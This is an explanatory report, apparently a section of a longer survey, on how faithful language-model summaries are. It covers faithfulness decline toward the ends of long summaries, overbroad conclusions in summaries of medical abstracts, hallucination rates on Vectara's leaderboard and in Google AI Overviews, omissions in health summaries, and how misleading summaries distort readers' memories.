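Llama's summaries became less faithful toward the end at all eight source lengths, and also when it summarized scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. Mistral's summaries showed no steady decline. The last part scored lowest at only two of the eight lengths, and the first part was often the least faithful.

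The team also asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words. Every model except Mistral still became less faithful toward the end, and the drop was about the same whether the source was 1,000 or 8,000 tokens long. The length of the source therefore seems to matter less than the length of the summary.

The scoring method may account for some of the decline. The entailment model was given only one source sentence at a time, so a correct claim that combined facts from two sentences could get a low score. Such claims are more likely at the end of a summary, which often draws the material together. The team also had GPT-4 score Llama's long summaries with FineSurE, comparing each sentence with the whole source. Faithfulness was 83.3% for sources of 1,000 tokens and 86.8% for sources of 8,000. The longer summaries were therefore no less faithful overall, though these averages can't show whether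 their endings were worse.

Yang and colleagues compared the faithfulness of Llama's summaries of news articles with that of human reference summaries. The human scores dipped in the middle and then recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in the final part. If Llama's scores fell because all writers put the main points first and leave the less certain material until last, the human scores should have fallen in the same way. The comparison is therefore evidence against that explanation, although it comes from one model and one collection of news.

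Another explanation is that as a summary grows, the model's attention shifts from the source to the summary itself. Yang and colleagues found that Llama put nearly four times as much attention on the last sentence of its summary as on the first or middle one. Mistral, whose faithfulness did not steadily decline, gave all three about the same amount. This is only a correlation, and it rests mainly on the contrast between two models that differ in many other ways. Differences in training could have produced both the attention pattern and the errors.

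The team tried four remedies on Llama, using sources of 7,000 tokens.

| Method | Average of parts 1–4 | Part 5 | Late drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarize in chunks, then merge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some of the comparisons between tokens | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| A Llama model trained to write long texts | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD, a form of context-aware decoding | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

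Summarizing in chunks nearly removed the drop in faithfulness near the end of the summary. AdaCAD, which favors words that the source makes more likely, raised the scores of the first four parts but didn't improve the last. Both methods averaged 0.77 over all five parts, so an overall score doesn't show that AdaCAD's errors were concentrated in the last fifth of the summary. Looking only at the late drop is also misleading, because AdaCAD widened it without making any part of the summary less faithful.

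Small differences between the methods may not mean much. In the main test, Llama's late drop at the same source length was 7.5 points without any remedy, compared with 10.3 here. When Yuan and Zhang had GPT-4.1 summarize in chunks, people rated the results no more faithful than ordinary summaries and somewhat less concise.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and three have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger and newer models may stay more faithful over long outputs. Asking for less text is the obvious remedy for models that become less faithful with length, but short summaries can also be unfaithful if they leave out the details that limit a claim.

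### How a summary makes findings too broad

One trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The patients were young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were already taking other drugs for it. Llama 3.3 70B summarized the result by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. The summary omits the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, which makes its claim much broader than the trial's finding.

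Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this problem in 4,900 summaries by 10 models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. The study counted a conclusion as broad if it had at least one of these features:

- It applies to a whole category without saying how many members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such claims *generics*.
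- It is in the present tense, which suggests that the result holds generally and not just for the people in the study.
- It recommends an action.

For the 100 medical abstracts, the table gives the percentage of texts with a broad conclusion. The models received either a plain request for a summary or one with an added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
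|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across the whole study, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this resembles how people can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they didn't test the idea. The instruction was also vague, and a model might not treat changing "improved" to "improves" as an inaccuracy unless the prompt says so. More specific wording may work better, such as telling the model to keep the researchers' caveats, as Liu and colleagues did for scientific papers.

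None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often their summaries had a broad conclusion. But 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had one, twice the rate of the abstracts, so the test may have been too small to detect a real difference.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other experts. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones.

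An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If 25% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, the odds would be 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives about 1.6 to 1, or 62%, still about two and a half times the human percentage. The comparison left out the Claude models, which stayed closest to the original abstracts. Writers in a university press office might generalize more than the *Journal Watch* experts.

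Shortening a text probably explains only part of this. Leaving out "over 26 weeks" saves words, but changing the tense doesn't. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. GPT-4 Turbo changed the past tense to the present in about a fifth of its summaries of the 200 abstracts. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 also reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. The study didn't vary the length of the summaries, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from brevity.

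Training a model on a conciseness score could teach it to omit the limits of a finding. If the reference summary includes only the claim that dulaglutide improved blood sugar control, then "over 26 weeks" counts as an extra claim, and removing it raises claim precision. Developers can avoid this by including the important limits in the list of key facts.

A broad conclusion may still be true. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence justified the broader claims, and dulaglutide may well work for patients unlike those in the trial. But someone who reads only the summary will think the study showed more than it did.

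*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics. It raises the possibility that models overuse these statements because they overrate their credibility. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge or related findings, which can be a good reason to accept a general claim. The study did not measure how often models write generics in summaries. The newest models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from early 2025, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to models released since.

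### How often models add unsupported content

The software company Vectara runs a public leaderboard that tracks unsupported content in summaries. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. Vectara prompts the models to use only the passage, infer nothing, and stay under 20% of the original length. Vectara's own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the percentage that score below 0.5.

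When Vectara introduced this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. These figures don't cover models released in 2026.

Several things may explain why a small, cheap model did best. The rate counts each summary as a whole, so longer summaries give the detector more chances to find a fault. Stronger models may also draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids. Reasoning could contribute too, since it slightly lowered faithfulness in OmniCSEval, but the leaderboard doesn't compare the same model with and without reasoning. Vectara also sells the detector, and a different checker might rank the models differently.

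Hallucination rates were higher on the new version of Vectara's leaderboard than on the previous one because the new articles are longer and harder, so the increase doesn't mean that the models got worse. Rates were higher for longer articles and for complex ones, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Vectara replaced the old set of 1,000 articles partly because the best models' scores had become too similar to tell apart.

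Rates from different studies differ even for the same model, as these results for GPT-5 show.

| Study | Material | What the rate counts | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Short passages that were hard for detectors | Sentences that are fabricated or contradict the source | 6% |
| Ding and colleagues | The same passages | The same, plus sentences in the "not sure" group | 22% |
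| Vectara | Articles of up to 32,000 tokens | Summaries that the detector flags | Over 10% |
| Hagar and colleagues | Up to 300 documents about TikTok | Answers with at least one unsupported statement | 40% |

Besides how strictly they define an error, the studies differ in the source material, the checker and the unit of counting.

A low error rate per claim can still mean a high error rate per summary. DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness score in OmniCSEval means that about 4% of its claims were unsupported, which looks much better than its rate of over 10% per summary on Vectara's leaderboard. But the summaries in OmniCSEval averaged roughly 22 claims. If errors occurred at random, about 60% of summaries that long would contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably lower, but it could still be well above Vectara's.

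### Google's AI Overviews

Unsupported content now reaches a very large audience through Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above ordinary search results. A version of Gemini writes them from web pages, which it cites. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Overviews on medical questions, Google Search has 2.5 billion monthly users.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. Google returned an Overview for 7,583 of them. The team used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and check each claim against the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine:

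- For 7.0% of claims, no cited page that the team could read mentioned the information. One Overview named AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of its cited pages mentioned AXS.
- Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. For example, an Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
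- For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

The checker was fairly reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 from each category, and agreed with 98. The main weakness was that the team couldn't read cited pages on social media and video sites, which may have supported some of the claims. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the 11.0% rate would fall to about 5.3%.

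Only 48% of claims in the climate category appeared to have support, mainly because many of those searches were about the weather, and the forecasts had changed by the time the team saved the cited pages. The Overviews may have been correct when Google wrote them, so the figure of one in nine is better read as an upper estimate.

About 58% of the Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The Overviews averaged 13 claims each, so if the errors had occurred at random, about 78% would have contained at least one. The errors evidently cluster in some Overviews. In the median Overview, the cited pages supported 93% of the claims, but in about 3% of Overviews they supported fewer than half.

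Better sources alone wouldn't solve this, because Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sources had little to do with how well the claims matched them. Readers could find these errors by opening the citations, but Overviews make that less likely. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

### Errors and omissions in health summaries

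Health was the most faithful category in the study of Overviews, where sources supported 94.8% of its claims. But checking claims against sources doesn't detect omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* describes an audit of Overviews about pregnancy and baby care in which the vast majority left out basic medical safeguards. Such an answer can be unsafe to follow even if its sources support every claim. A missing warning may matter more to a patient than extra details that are accurate but unnecessary.

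In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) measured several kinds of error in health summaries written for patients. They generated 500 artificial menstrual health records, with data such as sleep, heart rate and symptoms. Three models, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4-mini, summarized each record using three prompts. The first asked only for a summary, the second added rules such as keeping to the evidence and preserving uncertainty, and the third also supplied plain definitions of medical terms.

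| Prompt | Unsupported claims | Uncertain findings stated as definite |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 24.2% | 29.7% |
| With rules | 18.8% | 26.3% |
| With rules and definitions | 17.8% | 24.8% |

The rules reduced both kinds of error, though nearly a fifth of the claims still had no support. An example of the error in the last column is telling a patient "your cycle is irregular" when the data show only that it may be. Like the broad conclusions that Peters and Chin-Yee found, this error makes a finding sound stronger by removing a qualifier. However, the more careful summaries were harder to read and used more medical terms.

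The team measured omissions by listing the important fields in each record and counting those that the summary didn't convey. The rules had no consistent effect on this count, which fell for some models and rose for others. They told the model to say only what the evidence supports, which doesn't help it identify the evidence the patient needs.

These rates probably exaggerate the danger. The checker was an entailment model, which may reject a correct sentence because prose reads so differently from a list of data. For summaries written with definitions, the team counted the definitions as evidence too. In an early count, the rules seemed to lead models to invent diagnoses, but nearly all of these were mentions of pregnancy in explanations of fertility, and without them the rate was close to zero. Artificial records are also much tidier than a doctor's notes, so the results can't show how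 often a summary of real notes would contain a harmful error.

### What readers remember

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether readers who already know the material notice mistakes in a summary. They used short animated videos of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, and first asked two consumer AI systems to summarize them. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision. Someone who read only such a summary would not learn that the car hit the pedestrian, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

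The memory experiment had 331 participants, according to a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026). They watched the accident and, 24 to 48 hours later, read either an accurate or a misleading summary of it. Those who read the accurate summary remembered the key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read the misleading one. Telling participants that AI had written the summary made no difference, nor did their familiarity with AI or their trust in it.

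The 39-point gap is large, but the misleading summary didn't cause all of it. The accurate summary presumably helped people remember, so a group that read no summary would probably have scored somewhere in between. Participants also couldn't go back to the source, which was a video, whereas a reader who still has the source document can look up a doubtful claim.

An earlier experiment found a weaker effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than those who read an honest summary or no summary, but the difference could have been due to chance. Misleading conversations with a chatbot had a much clearer effect. The two results may be compatible, because the experiments used different materials and the harm probably depends on which detail is wrong.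 Still, other studies need to confirm the size of the effect in the newer study.

People can also underestimate how much a summary affects them. *First Impressions* (2026) studied where to place AI summaries alongside user reviews. Participants said they trusted the reviews more, and they ranked the AI summary as the more influential source about half as often as it actually was. The summary often influenced even people who had marked it as unhelpful, which suggests that a warning label will do little for readers who are already skeptical.
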